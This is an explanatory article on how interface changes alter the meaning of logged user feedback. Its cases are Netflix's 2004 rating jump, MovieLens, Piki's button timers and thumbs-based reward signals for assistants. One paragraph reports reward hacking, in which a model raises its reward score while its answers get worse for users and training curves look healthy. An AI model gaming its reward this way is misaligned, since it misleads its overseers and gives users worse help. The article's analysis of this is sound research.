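# How interface changes alter the meaning of user feedback in recommenders and AI assistants

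## What a feedback signal is and how an interface gives it meaning

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or posts to show users, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT write answers to users' requests. Companies improve both partly by logging what users do, such as playing an episode, hiding a post or clicking the thumbs-down under an answer. A *feedback signal* is a logged action that a system treats as evidence of what the user values.

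How good user feedback is as evidence depends partly on the interface. People can only press the buttons a designer provides, and many leave default settings unchanged. A new default, a moved button or a longer delay can therefore change which users produce an event and why, even though the event's name in the log stays the same. When that happens, a model trained on the log learns something different from what its builders think it learns.

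### From an action to a training label

The streaming service Disney+ turns plays into training data for its homepage without asking viewers for their opinions. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects viewing activity every day and discards accidental or negligible plays. It also keeps only the first time a profile engages with a title, because resuming a half-watched series is weak evidence of what the viewer would pick next. Each remaining play becomes a positive example with the label 1. For every positive example, the pipeline draws other titles at random from the catalogue and labels them 0, although the viewer may never have seen them on the screen. The model learns from these labels to predict how likely a viewer is to engage with a title, and for how long, and the homepage orders its titles by scores based on these predictions.

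Other recommenders predict more kinds of action. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the feed model of the social network X estimates the probability of 15 actions, including likes, replies, video views and blocks, and combines the estimates by weight. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description last updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long a user will look at a post and whether the user will share it or take a screenshot. It also lists the chance that a user clicks "Show more" *if* the page offers that option below the post. This last prediction is explicitly conditional on the interface. Likes and shares depend just as much on what the screen offers, but their entries omit that condition.

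An assistant has no catalogue to rank, so user feedback enters its training through reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them using *reward signals*, and training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal is a number that training pushes the model to increase, and it can be computed from user feedback. An April 2025 model update used a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

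Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to answers they have seen, but training needs scores for answers nobody has seen yet. Developers therefore often train a *reward model* to predict the feedback an answer would get, and use its predictions as the reward signal. OpenAI mentions only reward signals and does not say whether it used a reward model to turn the thumbs into those signals.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

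Researchers usually sort feedback signals by what the user meant to do. *Explicit feedback* is an action the user means as a judgment, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a vote. *Implicit feedback* is an action the user takes for another purpose but that the system treats as a judgment, such as playing a song, skipping it or asking a chatbot to try again.

Companies rely on implicit feedback mainly because it is plentiful, since giving it takes no extra effort from users. But it is ambiguous. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker point out in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* that a long viewing time can come from interest, trouble understanding the content or a distraction in the room. Implicit signals also tend to give only positive evidence, because a play counts in a title's favour while the absence of a play could mean almost anything.

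The border between the two kinds is blurry, and Jannach and colleagues prefer to describe them as a continuum. Someone may give a film four stars mainly as a reminder to themselves. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) report in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people on Twitter clicked the "favorite" button to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. A click on a heart or star therefore does not necessarily express a judgment. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people use feedback controls to shape their feeds, adds that the right interpretation depends on the system's functions as well as on the user.

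### Meaning as two likelihoods

Milli and colleagues treat whether a user values an item as a hidden variable and the user's logged actions as evidence about it. Their method relies most on one chosen action, whose probability must differ between users who value the item and users who do not. Otherwise, the action provides no information about value, however often it occurs.

The same idea gives a definition for any signal. The *meaning* of a signal, under a given interface, is a pair of likelihoods:

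P(action | valued, interface) and P(action | not valued, interface)

These likelihoods are the share of users who take the action among those who value the item, and the share who take it among those who do not. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the action provides no evidence, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more a single event should change an observer's opinion. A *shift in meaning* is a change in these likelihoods while the logged event keeps the same name.

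Suppose 1,000 viewers finish an episode, and 600 of them liked it. On the old interface, a viewer must press a play button to start the next episode. On the new one, the next episode starts automatically unless the viewer stops it.

| Invented figures | Play button | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, of the 600 who liked it | 480 (80%) | 570 (95%) |
| Continue, of the 400 who did not | 80 (20%) | 280 (70%) |
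| All who continue | 560 | 850 |
| Share of those continuing who liked it | 86% | 67% |
| Strength of continuing as evidence of liking | 4 | about 1.36 |
| Strength of stopping as evidence of not liking | 4 | 6 |

Viewers' tastes are the same in both columns. The log has 290 more continuations under autoplay, 200 of them from people who did not like the episode. Before any event is observed, the odds that a viewer liked it are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Without autoplay, a continuation multiplies those odds by 4, which gives 6 to 1, the 86% in the table. Under autoplay it multiplies them by only 1.36, which gives about 2 to 1 and raises the estimate from 60% to 67%. A team that kept counting each continuation as an 86% chance of a satisfied viewer would estimate about 729 satisfied viewers, when there are 600.

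Stopping, by contrast, has become more informative. With the play button, 440 people stop, many of whom liked the episode but did nothing. With autoplay, only 150 stop, and 120 of them disliked it. Stopping is now the rarer event but the more informative one (80% against 73%), which is a problem for a system that learns mainly from plays.

The damage is worst when a recommender compares items. A second invented episode has the same likelihoods, but only 300 of its 1,000 viewers liked it. If both episodes have a play button, the better-liked one leads by 560 continuations to 380. If both have autoplay, it still leads, but only by 850 to 775, so noise can more easily hide the difference. If only the less-liked episode has autoplay, that episode leads by 775 to 560. How closely real autoplay matches these numbers is an empirical question. Milli and colleagues presumed that autoplay had weakened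 video watching as a signal on Twitter, but did not measure the effect.

Milli and colleagues estimated how the route into an app affects the meaning of what a user does next. They compared two routes that existed side by side, rather than an interface before and after a change. A Twitter user could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in a tab inside the app, and in both cases the log recorded whether the user then stayed active for more than a set number of minutes. To estimate whether users who did this valued the notification, they needed an *anchor measure*, a separate measure of what users value against which to check a signal. They used the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who clicks it values the notification. From three days of data, they estimated a 90.6% chance that the user valued the notification after opening it from the home screen and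 staying active, but 64.1% after clicking on it in the tab and staying active.

Because Milli and colleagues set the starting chance of value at one half, these percentages convert easily into ratios. Staying active multiplies the odds of value by about 4.4 for users who came from the home screen. For users who came from the tab, it multiplies them by about 0.95, which barely changes them. Their explanation is that people in the tab were already using the app, so the notification accounts for little of the time they spent on it. These figures are inferred from a model, and the results were sensitive to how it was built. When an earlier version left out people's tendency to open a notification before clicking "See less often", most actions appeared to *lower* the chance of value.

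An interface change can also alter how often users take an action without visibly changing how much interest each action indicates. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) asked paid participants to pick a film from a streaming-style page and kept 444 valid responses. Some participants did the task twice, once clicking for a film's details and once hovering over it with the mouse. Hovering raised the number of positive events per session, meaning clicks or hovers of at least two seconds, from 3.34 to 4.93 when the page showed only posters and from 3.59 to 4.89 when it also showed a short description. Participants then rated how much they would like to see particular films on a seven-point scale. For each type of action, such as a long hover, the average rating did not differ significantly between the two interfaces.

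That pattern would be expected if the action became more common by the same proportion among people who value a film and people who do not. The likelihood ratio then stays the same, so each event should keep the same weight, but raw counts from the two interfaces are no longer comparable. However, with roughly 110 people in each comparison, the study could have missed a modest change in the ratio.

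### Four explanations for one rise

A shift in what feedback means is hard to distinguish from other changes using only the log. In the "Drifting" section of *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik distinguishes changes in who uses a system, in how people use it and in the system itself, any of which can be mistaken for a change in the world. He cites the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's advice to keep the measure the same when measuring change.

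For feedback signals, it helps to separate changes to the screen from changes to the logging code, because they need different repairs. A logging change alters the record of users' behaviour but not the behaviour itself. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gives two typical examples: a quantity that the software logged wrongly for a few days in September, and another that needs different code for data logged before and after a format change.

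Suppose, again with invented numbers, that continuations rise from 560 to 680 per 1,000 viewers. Each row below the starting point produces exactly that.

| What changed | Viewers who liked the episode | Continue if they liked it / if not | Continuations in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 80% / 20% | 560 |
| Tastes: the same people like it more | 800 | 80% / 20% | 680 |
| Users: fans have replaced casual viewers | 800 | 80% / 20% | 680 |
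| Logging code: 120 events count twice | 600 | 80% / 20% | 680 |
| Meaning: continuing takes less effort | 600 | 90% / 35% | 680 |

The recommender should promote the episode to its existing users if their tastes have changed, and to the newcomers if the users have changed. In the other two cases it shouldn't, because the episode is only as popular as it was before.

The meaning of a signal can also change without a redesign. Salganik retells an observation by the researcher Zeynep Tufekci, who followed the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey both on Twitter and in person. Protesters largely stopped using the protest hashtags even as the protests continued and grew. The people she interviewed told her that once everybody knew the topic, a hashtag wasted some of a tweet's limited characters. Interested users had become less likely to include a hashtag, so a researcher who counted hashtags would have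 concluded that interest was fading. Tufekci avoided this mistake because her interviews and in-person observation gave her evidence outside the log.

### Why the shift is silent

Engineers have good defences against changes in the format of data. If someone removes a column that a later program needs, as *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) illustrates, that program fails with an error when it runs. But a play event that consists of a user, a title and a time has the same three fields, correctly filled in, before and after autoplay is introduced, so it passes every format check. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists changes in how a source fills a field separately from changes in the data's structure, and warns that the visible symptom of a failure usually appears several steps away from its cause.

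The division of labour in a large company makes this worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one team owns an input signal and another owns the model that uses it, so the signal can change at any time. Even an unannounced correction can do harm if the model has adapted to a slightly inaccurate signal. A designer who introduces autoplay need not touch the signal's code, and may not know that a model counts a play as a sign that the user likes the item.

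The usual dashboards do little to reveal the problem because the change looks like success. In the invented autoplay example, continuations rise by half. The model may also appear to improve, since even a rule that predicts "continues" for every viewer is right 56% of the time with the play button and 85% of the time with autoplay. This accuracy measures how well a model predicts continuation, which is now a weaker sign of the viewer's judgment.

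Assistants can have the same problem with their reward signals. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes training runs in which a model learns to score highly with the reward model while its answers get worse for users. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The training curves look healthy throughout. An interface change is a different problem because it can make the signal wrong without the model exploiting anything, but the training curves can look just as healthy.

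Bajaj separates failures that a team could detect with the data it already has from failures that no available measurement can reveal. If a team has only a count of continuations, the rise from 560 to 680 falls in the second group, and studying the count more closely will not help. The team needs other information, such as the date the screen changed or what a sample of viewers says about the episode.

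## The jump in Netflix ratings in 2004, and MovieLens as a contrast

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, published a large log of its subscribers' film ratings, giving outside researchers a rare chance to look for such a change. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions of further ratings beat its own by 10%. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, count 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users. Each rating is a whole number of stars from 1 to 5, with a date. The log was a sample of Netflix's full database, which held over 1.9 billion ratings.

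In early 2004 the mean rating in this log jumps from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. The best-known analysis of the jump is *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) by Yehuda Koren, a Yahoo researcher on the team that later won the prize. Koren plotted the mean over time, and each point averaged 100,000 ratings, so noise is far too small to explain a jump of 0.2 stars.

Others had already noticed that ratings were rising. Less than four weeks after the release, Grigorik (2006), in *Dissecting the Netflix Dataset*, reported that the mean had moved from 3.4 in 1998 to 3.8 in 2005, and wondered whether early adopters were more discerning. He described a steady drift, but Koren's finer-grained plot showed that much of the rise came in a single jump.

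Oddities in the data probably don't explain the jump. Koren dates the first ratings to 31 December 1999, while Feuerverger and colleagues give October 1998. Koren's date fits his timing of the jump, since about 1,500 days into the data works out as February 2004. Netflix also said that it had altered some entries to protect subscribers' privacy. *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* reports that a check on two subscribers found 1 altered rating out of 306 for one and 5 out of 229 for the other. Even if every alteration had moved a rating by four stars, changes at that combined rate would shift the mean by less than 0.05.

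Contestants had to account for the jump because the ratings Netflix asked them to predict were chosen from among the most recent. The mean was 3.67 in a sample Netflix built to resemble those hidden ratings, compared with 3.60 in the main file, so a team that relied on the long-run average would have guessed too low.

### Koren's three explanations

One possible explanation is that Netflix became better at steering people to films that suited them, through improvements to Cinematch, its recommender system, or to the screens that displayed its suggestions. About 60% of rentals came from Cinematch's suggestions, so an improvement there could have affected a great many ratings. If this explains the whole jump, five stars meant the same thing before and after 2004, and people were watching more films they thought deserved five stars.

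Koren's second idea was that people had begun to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had changed the wording beside the stars. When he wrote, five stars meant "loved it" and four meant "really liked it". He suggested that five stars might once have meant something more objective, such as "superb movie", which is a higher standard. Someone can love a silly comedy without thinking it superb. Such a change in wording would shift the meaning of five stars and make people who enjoyed a film more likely to give it that rating.

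The remaining explanation was that the user base had changed. Most people in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and they may have been less demanding than the early adopters.

Koren tested whether newcomers caused the jump by looking only at people who had rated films before 2003. Their ratings also shifted strongly upward from early 2004, so newcomers cannot be the main cause, and Koren rejected the hypothesis. He did not report the size of the shift among these early users, so newcomers may still have contributed a little to the overall jump.

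Leaving some users out of the analysis cannot show whether ratings rose because people were better matched with films or because the rating scale changed, since either would lead the same people to give higher ratings. To tell the two apart, Koren had to estimate how much of each rating came from general habits and how much from the fit between the person and the film.

### Separating habits from taste

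Koren called the part of a rating that does not depend on this fit the *baseline*:

b_ui(t) = μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t)

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the film, *t* is the day of the rating and μ is the overall average rating. b_u(t) is how far above or below average this user tends to rate at that time, and b_i(t) is how far above or below average people tend to rate this film. In Koren's illustration, the overall average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than an average film, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 stars less than an average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

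Both of the last two terms change over time, but at different speeds. A film's general popularity changes slowly, so Koren split the six years into 30 periods of roughly ten weeks and gave each film a separate adjustment for each period:

b_i(t) = b_i + b_i,Bin(t)

The first part is the film's lasting advantage or disadvantage, and the second is its adjustment for the period that contains day *t*.

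Users needed more detail:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The first part is again the lasting one. The second lets a user become gradually more generous or more severe, at a personal rate α_u. Here dev_u(t) is the number of days between day *t* and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign for earlier days. Because of the power, a gap ten times as long counts only about 2.5 times as much. The last part, b_u,t, applies to one user on one day. Koren included it because a person's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value. He suggested that the cause might be the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account.

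People also differ in how much of the scale they use, and one person's use of it can change. Koren allowed for this by multiplying the film's part of the baseline by a user-specific factor, c_u(t), which also has a lasting part and a daily part:

b_ui(t) = μ + b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t + (b_i + b_i,Bin(t)) · c_u(t)

If Joe's factor were 0.6 on some day, for instance, the half star that *Titanic* usually gains would add only 0.3 to his rating.

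Koren's model adds the fit between person and film, which he called the *interaction*, to the baseline. It describes each film by a list of numbers, which might reflect traits such as how much comedy or action it has, and each user by a matching list of preferences. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a positive number when the film suits the user and a negative one when it doesn't. The model also uses which films a person chose to rate, regardless of the stars given, and lets the person's preferences change over time. A computer finds the values of all these terms by minimising the squared errors on known ratings plus a penalty on large values, which keeps a few ratings from producing extreme estimates.

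### A slope and a step

Koren followed the two parts separately through the six years. The interaction part began rising in early 2004 and kept rising steadily. The baseline part rose in a single step around day 1,500, which was clear but smaller than the rise in the interaction part. He took the steady rise as support for better matching and the step as a hint that something else had shifted the whole rating scale. On his reading, both explanations may be partly right.

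The baseline depends on which films people rate, which weakens the step as evidence for a changed scale. If Netflix redesigned its pages in early 2004 to feature films that nearly everybody likes, people would have rated more films with a high b_i, and the average baseline would have risen even if nobody had changed how they used the stars. Koren did not report the split with the selection of films held fixed, which would have helped to rule this out.

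The slope is ambiguous too. *Is seeing believing?* (2003), a study of recommender interfaces, reports that people tend to rate towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it is accurate. If Netflix had made its predicted ratings more prominent, members might have given recommended films higher ratings for that reason alone. In Koren's model, their conformity could then have looked like a better match. There is no evidence that Netflix did this in 2004, but the split alone could not reveal it if it had.

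The jump also complicated the question of why older films get higher ratings. Either people choose older films more carefully, or older films are better. Koren measured a film's age from its first rating in the data and found that the baseline rose mainly between ages 1,000 and 1,500 days, which might suggest that older films are better. But any rating of a film older than 1,500 days must date from after the jump. When he kept only ratings from after the jump, about 44 million of them, the baseline stopped rising with age while the interaction continued to rise. Careful choice was therefore the likelier explanation, but a researcher who did not know about the jump could easily have concluded that older films are better.

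### Predicting stars whose meaning may have changed

The prize's error measure was the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better and large errors count heavily. Koren added the time-dependent terms one at a time and tested each version on ratings that users made after the ones in their training data.

| Baseline | Error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes over time | 0.9799 |
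| Film averages change | 0.9771 |
| User averages also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| User averages also vary by day | 0.9605 |
| Users' scales also change | 0.9555 |
| Cinematch, for comparison | 0.9514 |

The biggest improvement came from the daily user terms. With a changing scale as well, the baseline almost matched Netflix's own recommender, even though the baseline contained nothing about any individual's taste in films. Koren's full model, which used 200 numbers to describe each film, reached 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for a similar model without the time terms.

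Nobody can know a user's mood on a future day, so the model sets its daily terms to zero for days it has not seen, according to the version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* in *Communications of the ACM*. The terms still help because they account for one-day effects in past ratings. If someone gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model attributes them to that evening rather than to a love of all those films.

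The same mechanism can absorb a site-wide change. Koren's formula has no term for the date alone, so the fitting process had to spread the 2004 step over the films' ten-week adjustments and the users' own terms. This is convenient because the model can adapt without anyone knowing what happened. However, the model is fitted only to predict star ratings, so a low error could not show whether the old or the new ratings were better evidence of what members valued. To learn that, Koren would have needed an anchor measure, such as a survey from both periods.

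Koren tried giving ratings less weight the older they were, which is an obvious response to a shift in meaning. He tested several rates of decay with two types of model. Predictions became more accurate as he weakened the decay and were best with none, even though users did change their tastes and rating scales. He argued that old preferences often persisted, and that old ratings also helped to reveal which films appeal to the same people, which matters when most users have rated only a small part of the catalogue.

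He instead kept every rating but mainly compared those that a user gave close together in time. Two high ratings from the same week in 2001 suggest that the films have something in common, whatever five stars meant at the time. Ratings given five years apart are weaker evidence, because the user's taste may have changed in between. In a model built on similarities between films, adding this and the other time effects reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

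These results are a good reason not to discard a log just because the screen has changed. But they do not settle what to do after a known redesign, because Koren tested gradual decay rather than a cutoff at February 2004, and he judged the models by how well they predicted later star ratings.

### An explanation nobody has confirmed

The change of wording remains a hypothesis. Koren himself called it "hypothetical" and wrote that finding the cause might require more information about the circumstances. Netflix had published the films' titles and release years and the date of every rating, but contestants had no record of changes to the rating screen to compare with this data.

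Accounts of the finding differ on what caused the jump. In July 2009, Science 2.0 found the change of wording a "somewhat more appealing" explanation than better recommendations. It gave the old labels as "excellent, good, fair", which are not the words in Koren's example. A blog post from the same month, *Time effects in recommendations*, mentioned only new site features that showed people more films they liked. In 2012, Feuerverger and colleagues listed a change in the definitions of the ratings, the introduction of a recommender and a change in customers as possible causes, but wrote that the real cause was unknown. Netflix does not appear to have explained the jump since.

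The jump in ratings was measured, including among early users. Its division into a slope and a step was inferred from a model, and the idea that new wording caused the step is a guess. It is also uncertain whether the rating screen changed at all. Dated screenshots from 2003 and 2004 could settle that, but a change on the right date would not prove that the wording raised the ratings.

### MovieLens: new screens, steady ratings

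MovieLens, a film recommendation site that opened in 1997, certainly changed its screens, but its ratings did not jump as Netflix's did. The site belongs to GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota that has published the site's ratings and history.

MovieLens users originally chose a whole number of stars from a drop-down menu, and a legend at the top of the page explained what each number meant. In 2003 the site introduced half-stars, the most requested feature in a survey of users, according to Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. GroupLens later replaced the menu with a row of clickable stars and removed the legend in the fourth major version of the site.

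GroupLens expected that such changes might skew the ratings, but when its researchers plotted the mean, median and spread for each month over 17 years, they found a "surprisingly consistent distribution". Gilbert and colleagues add that the broad trends did not change when the legend disappeared. This is weak evidence against the idea that a few words beside the stars could have changed Netflix's average by 0.2. But removing an explanation is different from replacing it, and regular users may well have remembered the old legend.

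Ratings can change meaning even when their distribution stays stable, and the half-stars are a good example. Before 2003, a user who felt that a film deserved three and a half stars had to choose between 3 and 4. Afterwards, the same user could enter 3.5. For anyone who used half-stars, a 4 became a narrower judgment. The average can still stay almost the same, since some people had been rounding up and others down.

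A change in what ratings mean can even reverse the ranking of films without changing the overall statistics. Suppose 100 people rate a documentary and a silly comedy. If they rate for quality, they all give the documentary 5 and the comedy 3. If they rate for enjoyment, the scores are swapped. Both logs contain 100 fives and 100 threes, so the mean, median and spread are identical, but a recommender trained on the log would promote a different film in each case.

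The effects of two changes can also cancel out. MovieLens ordered films by predicted rating alone until its fourth version, which gave 10% of the weight to how many ratings a film had recently received. People can rate only films they have seen, and they mostly rate those the site displays, so the new order may have changed which films got rated at the same time as the new stars changed how people rated them. At some point GroupLens also dropped its requirement that newcomers rate 15 films before getting recommendations, which 12.6% of users had failed to complete. That may have let in less patient people. None of this shows that the meaning of MovieLens ratings changed, but it could have changed even though the line on the chart stayed flat.

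Some evidence suggests that the same number of stars meant different things on the two sites. *Towards an objective ranking in online reputation systems* (2014) found that lists of the best films improved on MovieLens when the value of a 4 was moved closer to 3, and on Netflix when it was moved closer to 5. The gains were only a few per cent, and the sites differed in their users and films as well as their screens, so the result does not isolate the effect of the interface. It does suggest that researchers should not pool the two sets of ratings as if they were on one scale.

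### From stars to thumbs

By 2017 Netflix had concluded that star ratings were poor evidence of what members wanted to watch. Variety reported that Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice president, told journalists that users would give documentaries five stars and silly movies three, yet watch the silly movies more often. Another executive, Neil Hunt, said in Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system in favor of 'thumbs-up, thumbs-down'* that people tried to be critics, so someone might enjoy a bad film and still give it two stars, which the system would treat as dislike. By then the labels ran from "hated" to "loved". If Netflix did reword them around 2004 to ask about enjoyment, many members were still rating quality.

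In April 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributed confusion about the stars partly to other websites, where a star rating contributes to a public average. The stars Netflix displayed were instead predictions for each member. Members who misunderstood this might rate a film as a reviewer advising strangers, when the recommender needed ratings that reflected their own taste. Netflix also replaced the predicted stars with a "% Match" score.

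Unlike the events of 2004, the switch from stars to thumbs came with an experiment. In a 2016 A/B test, Netflix randomly assigned members to different versions of the service, and hundreds of thousands of them tried the thumbs. They gave three times as many ratings. The extra ratings are useful for a system that needs data, but they do not show that each thumb is better evidence than a star. Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, gave a more relevant finding to Quartz, saying that thumbs matched what people played more closely than stars did.

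Even that comparison treats what members play as the standard. A tired viewer may put on a sitcom most evenings and still value the occasional documentary more. Yellin said that Netflix had made ratings less important because members' behaviour was the more important signal. The agreement between thumbs and plays cannot justify that decision about which evidence to trust. In these public accounts, Netflix did not say how much the agreement had improved, or report any survey of whether members were happier with what they watched.

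Netflix, which had collected more than 10 billion star ratings at one point, kept them and said it would continue using members' past stars to personalise their suggestions, although the stars no longer appeared on screen. The shift was at least easy to see, because a thumb is a different event from a star. But Netflix had to combine the two kinds of rating, and it did not explain how. Three stars had meant "liked it", which would make them a thumbs-up, but a member who rated like a critic might have given three stars to a favourite comedy or to a film they would never watch again.

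Netflix later added a two-thumbs-up button, as a former employee recounts in Predictive Analytics World. Before that, a single thumbs-up could mean that a viewer adored a series or only mildly liked it. Once the most enthusiastic viewers had a stronger option, a single thumbs-up probably came to mean milder approval, even though its button remained.

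## A delay before the like button in a music app

Piki, a small music discovery app, plays 30-second clips and requires the user to rate each one "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before moving on. At first, all three buttons worked as soon as a clip started. On 21 February 2021, Piki added timers that unlocked "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. The button names stayed the same. Unlike the jump in Netflix's ratings, this change has a known date and purpose. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings from before and after the change, and also analysed a randomised trial of different waits.

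### Why Piki made people wait

Piki's users cannot search for songs or skip them. A clip repeats until they rate it, even if they close the app and come back. This avoids a problem with the Netflix log, where people chose which films to rate, but some users may press a button just to reach the next clip. Piki also paid for ratings, at $1 per "level" according to IndiePulse Music Magazine's *Piki Launches Quantitative Music Discovery* (2021), so some users had a reason to tap through the clips quickly.

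Careless likes were a commercial problem because Piki sold its combined ratings to artists and record labels, according to Columbia University's *Piki*. Most songs had only a few ratings, so a user who liked everything could noticeably raise the scores of whichever songs the app played for that user.

Stoikov and Wen (2021), in *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders*, describe the timers as an incentive to vote truthfully. (Sasha Stoikov helped build Piki and also co-wrote the later study.) The 3-second wait gives every song a chance, and the longer waits make users spend time on a song before they can praise it.

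With the delay, a like also shows that the user was willing to wait three seconds longer than a dislike required. That wait matters little to someone who is enjoying the song, but more to someone who is bored or in a hurry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the timers reduce the share of listeners who press "like" from 90% to 80% among those who value a song, and from 45% to 20% among those who don't. A like used to double the odds that the listener valued the song, and now it quadruples them. But a dislike is now weaker evidence that the listener did *not* value the song, multiplying those odds by 4 instead of 5.5, because some impatient listeners press "dislike" on songs they enjoy. Anyone rating purely for money also has a new reason to press "dislike", because it unlocks first.

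### Before and after the timers

Shahout and colleagues first used the launch as a *natural experiment*, a comparison based on a change that researchers did not make for the study. They analyzed ratings from the six months before and after the launch, excluding users and songs with fewer than 10 ratings. This left 141,096 ratings by 396 users before the timers and 100,818 ratings by 1,071 users after.

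Users' feedback became more negative, as one would expect when liking a song takes longer. The share of dislikes rose, and the share of users who liked every song they heard fell from about 10% to about 3%.

More dislikes do not by themselves make ratings more informative. A like can come from a user who likes most songs, or it can go to a song that most users like, and only the second kind tells a record label much about the song. To separate the two, Shahout and colleagues scored a dislike as 0, a like as 1 and a super-like as 2, and used a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. In simplified form, theirs was:

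predicted rating = constant + *a* × (user's average for other songs) + *b* × (song's average from other users) + adjustments

They measured both averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much users or songs typically differ. If *b* is 0.1, a song whose average is one standard deviation higher gets a predicted rating 0.1 points higher. The adjustments account for whether Piki picked the song for that user or at random, and for how many ratings went into each average.

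The user's weight, *a*, hardly changed after the timers were added, going from about 0.27 to 0.28. The song's weight, *b*, rose from about 0.06 to 0.11, which is more than chance would easily explain. Ratings still depended more on the user than on the song, but the ratio of the user's weight to the song's fell from about four to about two and a half.

The user's weight shouldn't be treated as pure error, because someone who presses like on nearly every song may really enjoy nearly every song. This person's likes are of little use to a record label that wants to know whether a song is good, but a recommender choosing their next song can treat them as signs of enjoyment. The regression can't distinguish this listener from one who presses like carelessly.

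The effects of generous and picky users might also cancel out once a song has enough ratings. To check this, Shahout and colleagues randomly split each song's ratings into two halves and predicted its average in one half from its average in the other and from how generous its raters had been elsewhere. The raters' generosity was still the better predictor. The weight on the song's other-half average was 0.30 after Piki added the timers, compared with 0.22 before, but chance could account for the difference. The evidence that timers improved single ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved song averages, which are closer to what Piki sold.

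### A changed set of users

The user base changed between the two periods. IndiePulse Music Magazine reported in June 2021 that Piki had released the app that spring, which was within the six months after the timers were introduced. The number of users in the data almost tripled, while average ratings per user fell from about 356 to 94. Newcomers who tried the app for a few days may have rated differently from a small group of heavy users, regardless of the timers.

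Some evidence suggests that existing users changed too. Shahout and colleagues measured how closely each user's average rating matched from one month to the next over 16 months. The match weakened noticeably when the app introduced the timers. Newcomers cannot explain this, because the comparison includes only people who were active in both months. The weaker match suggests that the timers affected some users much more than others, but it does not show how much of the overall rise in dislikes came from existing users.

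The song's weight could also have risen simply because songs had more ratings after the timers were added. In the data used for the main regression, each song had 21 ratings on average before the timers and 31 afterwards. The mean of 31 ratings is less noisy than the mean of 21, so it predicts better even if nobody rates more carefully. The regression adjusts for the number of ratings, but this may not remove the effect completely.

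### A longer wait for "like"

The later trial avoided most of these problems by assigning users at random to three versions of the app. In all three, "dislike" unlocked after 3 seconds and "super-like" after 12, but "like" unlocked after 3, 6 or 9 seconds, depending on the version.

| Wait for "like" | Users (with at least 10 ratings) | Dislike | Like | Super-like | Weight of the song |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
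| 3 seconds | 429 (389) | 40% | 48% | 12% | 0.13 |
| 6 seconds | 331 (308) | 43% | 42% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 9 seconds | 408 (375) | 42% | 40% | 17% | 0.17 |

The percentages in the three columns are approximate. They come from the settings of a simulation that Shahout and colleagues tuned to match the trial, on the assumption that those settings are shares of all ratings.

A longer wait for "like" mostly moved people to "super-like", not to "dislike". Shahout and colleagues suggest that this is because someone who has already waited 9 seconds needs to wait only 3 more to give the highest rating. With the shortest wait for "like", the same step up takes 9 more seconds. A super-like also saves the song to a playlist, so the user gets something in return for the wait.

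The super-like button had the same name, timer and function in all three versions, yet people used it about 50% more often in the 9-second version than in the 3-second one. Its meaning probably shifted because a neighbouring button changed. Some of the extra super-likes must have come from people who would otherwise have given an ordinary like. A team that checked only for changes to the super-like button would have missed the change to its neighbour.

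The average score would also have been misleading. With the shares in the table, it rises from 0.71 to 0.75 as the wait for "like" gets longer, because a super-like counts double. The original timers had made ratings more negative, so an engineer could easily conclude from the trial that longer waits make people more generous.

Longer waits made single ratings somewhat more informative about songs. The song's weight rose from 0.13 to 0.17 between the shortest and longest waits. Because Piki assigned the waits at random, this is better causal evidence than the comparison over time. But even the 3-second group had to wait before rating, so the trial compares longer and shorter waits for "like" and cannot show what happens without timers.

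Other results from the trial are less favourable. When Shahout and colleagues repeated their test on song averages, they found no significant differences between the groups. One aim of the timers was to make rating habits more alike, but users' average scores were slightly more spread out with longer waits. The variance of these averages was 0.092 with the shortest wait and 0.121 with the longest, with margins of error that slightly overlap.

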